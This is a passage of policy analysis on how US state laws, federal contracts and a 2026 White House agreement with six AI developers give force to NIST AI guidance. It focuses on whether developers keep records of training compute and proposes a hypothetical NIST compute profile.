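The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. Fines run up to $200,000 for each violation that a company can't fix.

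To use the defence, a company has to discover the violation itself. One way to qualify is to find it through an internal review while substantially complying with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. A company that first learns of the violation from the attorney general cannot use this clause, even if it followed the Profile carefully.

The attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance and known limitations, along with other documents reasonably needed for an investigation. Those documents could include compute logs, but a FLOP total would rarely help prove discrimination. A company that fine-tuned a model with 10²² FLOP can use the same defence, on the same terms, as one that trained a model with 10²⁶.

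Because the Act refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, NIST can change what the Texas defence requires without a vote by the Texas legislature. If NIST added a compute record to the Profile, companies would have a modest legal reason to keep one.

The EU gives its voluntary Code of Practice a similar role, with clearer consequences for developers who don't sign. Kodama and Chen quote the European Commission's guidance that these developers should explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. Non-signatories such as Meta may also face more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about their methods.

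### Colorado and Montana

Colorado's 2024 AI Act gave the AI RMF force in two ways. The Act covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It required businesses using these systems to run a risk management programme that took account of the latest AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. It also gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation, if they otherwise followed one of those frameworks.

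Colorado's legislature delayed the Act's start from February to June 2026. It appears to have replaced the Act in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, which starts in January 2027 and omits both the programme and the NIST defence. Companies that adopted the AI RMF mainly to comply with the Act may therefore have lost their legal reason for using it. The 2024 Act had no compute threshold and didn't require a FLOP figure, so the change doesn't affect compute records.

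Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) mostly limits government restrictions on computing. Any state or local restriction on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A separate section requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by an AI system to write a risk management policy that considers the latest AI RMF or another recognised standard. A power company could write this policy without knowing how much compute was used to develop the model it bought.

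The Act could make compute reporting harder to introduce in Montana. A rule that only required a developer to file its FLOP total would probably survive a legal challenge, because filing a number doesn't stop anyone from using a computer. A ban on training until the state had approved the filing would be much easier to challenge. The Act doesn't bind federal agencies, so BIS could still require reports from a data centre in Montana.

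### SB 53 and promises that bind the developer

SB 53 requires large developers above California's compute threshold to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The clause doesn't name the AI RMF, but a developer could reasonably cite it there.

The framework then binds the company that wrote it. According to Kodama and Chen, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces SB 53's usual fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives voluntary guidance more force than the Texas defence does, but only as far as the developer's own wording goes. Compare two sentences that a developer might publish:

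- "Our risk management is informed by the NIST AI RMF."
- "We record the training compute of every run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and keep the logs for five years."

It would be hard to prove that a company had broken the first, because the AI RMF leaves so many decisions to its users. If the company deleted its logs after two years, it would clearly have broken the second. California's protection for employees who report violations would also apply.

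A cautious lawyer would recommend the first sentence, because a developer that uses the second gains little and risks fines. A developer that regrets a promise can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 could enforce a promise to keep a compute record, but it gives developers no reason to make one.

### Contracts

A contract can make NIST's cybersecurity guidance compulsory. NIST Special Publication 800-171 covers the protection of sensitive government information on contractors' computers, and a standard clause in US defence contracts requires companies that hold such information to follow it. Contractors score themselves, with a maximum of 110, and report the result.

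One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a score of 104, but an outside consultant later put it at minus 142. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the Justice Department's claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government to get paid. The Pentagon has since begun to phase in outside certification for some contractors, which suggests it no longer considers self-scoring sufficient.

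The AI RMF would be harder to use this way. An assessor can mark each requirement in 800-171 as met or unmet, but NIST lets AI RMF users choose which outcomes to pursue. A contract that only required a supplier to "follow the AI RMF" would probably lead to arguments about what that meant. A buyer who wanted a compute record could get one much more easily by requiring the supplier to record the chip types, chip-hours and dates for each model, keep the records for five years and allow the buyer to inspect them.

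The federal government already attaches conditions to the AI it buys or uses. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a July 2025 order that stops federal agencies from using models with ideological biases. A contract clause on compute would be no harder to write, but it would apply only to companies that want to sell to the government.

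Most private buyers have little reason to bargain for compute records, because they care about price and performance. A company that plans to fine-tune a model heavily and sell the result in the EU does have a reason, because it needs the original training compute to apply the Commission's one-third test. The obvious way to get that figure is through the purchase contract.

### The White House's Joint Commitment

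On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a two-page agreement on frontier AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

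1. Set up internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that prevent models from hacking or otherwise accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. Have an internal team check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
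4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports.

None of these steps concerns compute. The auditor assesses the company's controls, so it would examine training logs only if the company had made compute tracking one of them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, makes the broader objection that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable and sees a path towards self-regulation, though he too thinks the commitment leaves questions unanswered.

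The list of signatories is also poorly suited to tracking compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent large amounts of hardware to OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign. Nvidia signed, but the four steps cover models, not the chips it sells.

The agreement carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. Duball points out that Trump left the FTC out when he listed agencies that could deal with bad actors. Still, Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the White House task force that now works with the signatories.

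The agreement originally had no deadlines either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form their internal teams, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting. They have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before any outside review was complete.

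Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised to. They also quote the agreement's suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress codified the steps unchanged, the US would require safety audits but still have no compute record.

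Other voluntary federal measures also leave out training compute. The June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days of access to a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Testers can learn a lot about a model's behaviour in 30 days, but not how many operations its developer used to train it. In October, the White House task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), but this does not cover large training runs that go to plan.

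### A thought experiment: a NIST compute profile

NIST could fill the gap in its own guidance with a profile on training compute, though it has not announced one. Andre Barbe's 2022 request came closest to proposing one, but he did not propose a full record. The argument for a profile would be that US developers lack a shared rule for counting compute, and that such a rule would give them a standard record to keep, which regulators could then use.

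The premise about counting rules is the easiest to defend. Suppose a developer trains a model as follows:

| Component | FLOP | In the EU's cumulative total? | In California's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Unclear |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | Probably not |
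| **Total** | | **1.05 × 10²⁶** | **0.9 or 1.05 × 10²⁶** |

SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. The developer is covered if California includes it. Otherwise, the developer is below the threshold of 10²⁶ and has no obligations to the state.

NIST couldn't settle that question, because only California's courts and legislature can decide what the state's law means. It could also make matters worse by adding a third definition to those of the EU and California. NIST could avoid this by using a profile to ask developers to record each component separately, as in the table, instead of one official total. Each regulator could then apply its own rule to the same record. Developers would also have less work when a legislature changed its rule on synthetic data.

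A record of how much computation a model's training took would fit the NIST AI Risk Management Framework well enough, because NIST (2023) describes transparency as extending to model training. Some people at NIST might object that a compute profile doesn't belong in a framework meant for every kind of AI, but NIST writes profiles because general guidance can't cover everything. The framework also leaves the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgement, but a compute profile needn't include a threshold.

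It is less clear whether developers would use the form. They would have no duty to report anything and could ignore the profile as easily as they can ignore the rest of the AI RMF. The legal routes would help only a little. Texas's defence names the Generative AI Profile, so the compute record might count only if NIST put it in that document rather than in a separate profile. SB 53 would be a better fit, because a developer that cited the profile as a national standard could then be liable for failing to follow it, though citing it would still be voluntary.

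The largest developers also have less need for a form, because those that sell in the EU already have to document their training compute and the Commission's guidelines give them a method. The profile would be most useful to American developers with no European business, probably a much smaller group, and to companies that want to compare their suppliers.

The claim about regulators has a different problem, which is that NIST has no power to inspect. A standard form makes reported figures easier to compare but doesn't ensure they are accurate. MORSECORP had a detailed federal scoring method to follow and still reported a score that was far too high. It took an outside assessor to find the error and the Justice Department to make the company pay for it.

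Bodies other than NIST could do the inspecting. BIS could adopt the profile's method if it revived its compulsory survey, and Congress could require the FRONTIER Act's auditors to check the record. A common format would make the auditors' work cheaper because they would know which logs to expect. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment could act faster than BIS or Congress. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could adopt a common compute record and have their auditors check it without waiting for NIST. A profile would do almost nothing to get figures from reluctant developers, but it seems worth writing mainly because it would cost little and save time later if a law required the figures.

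Politics could stop NIST from writing the profile or lead it to withdraw one. The White House lists among its achievements the removal of Biden's AI policies, which included the compute reports, and a December 2025 order against "varying State laws". Those state laws give NIST's guidance much of its force. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI, according to Duball. NIST is already revising the AI RMF on the White House's instructions.

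A counting method without a threshold would be less vulnerable to revocation than Biden's reporting scheme because it would place no duty on anyone. The 10²⁶ threshold now appears in a bill with a Republican sponsor, even though the order that introduced it was revoked. The Generative AI Profile also remained in place after the revocation. If a later administration withdrew a compute profile, it would immediately cease to apply under laws that refer to the latest version of NIST's guidance. A contract could avoid this by naming the edition it relies on.
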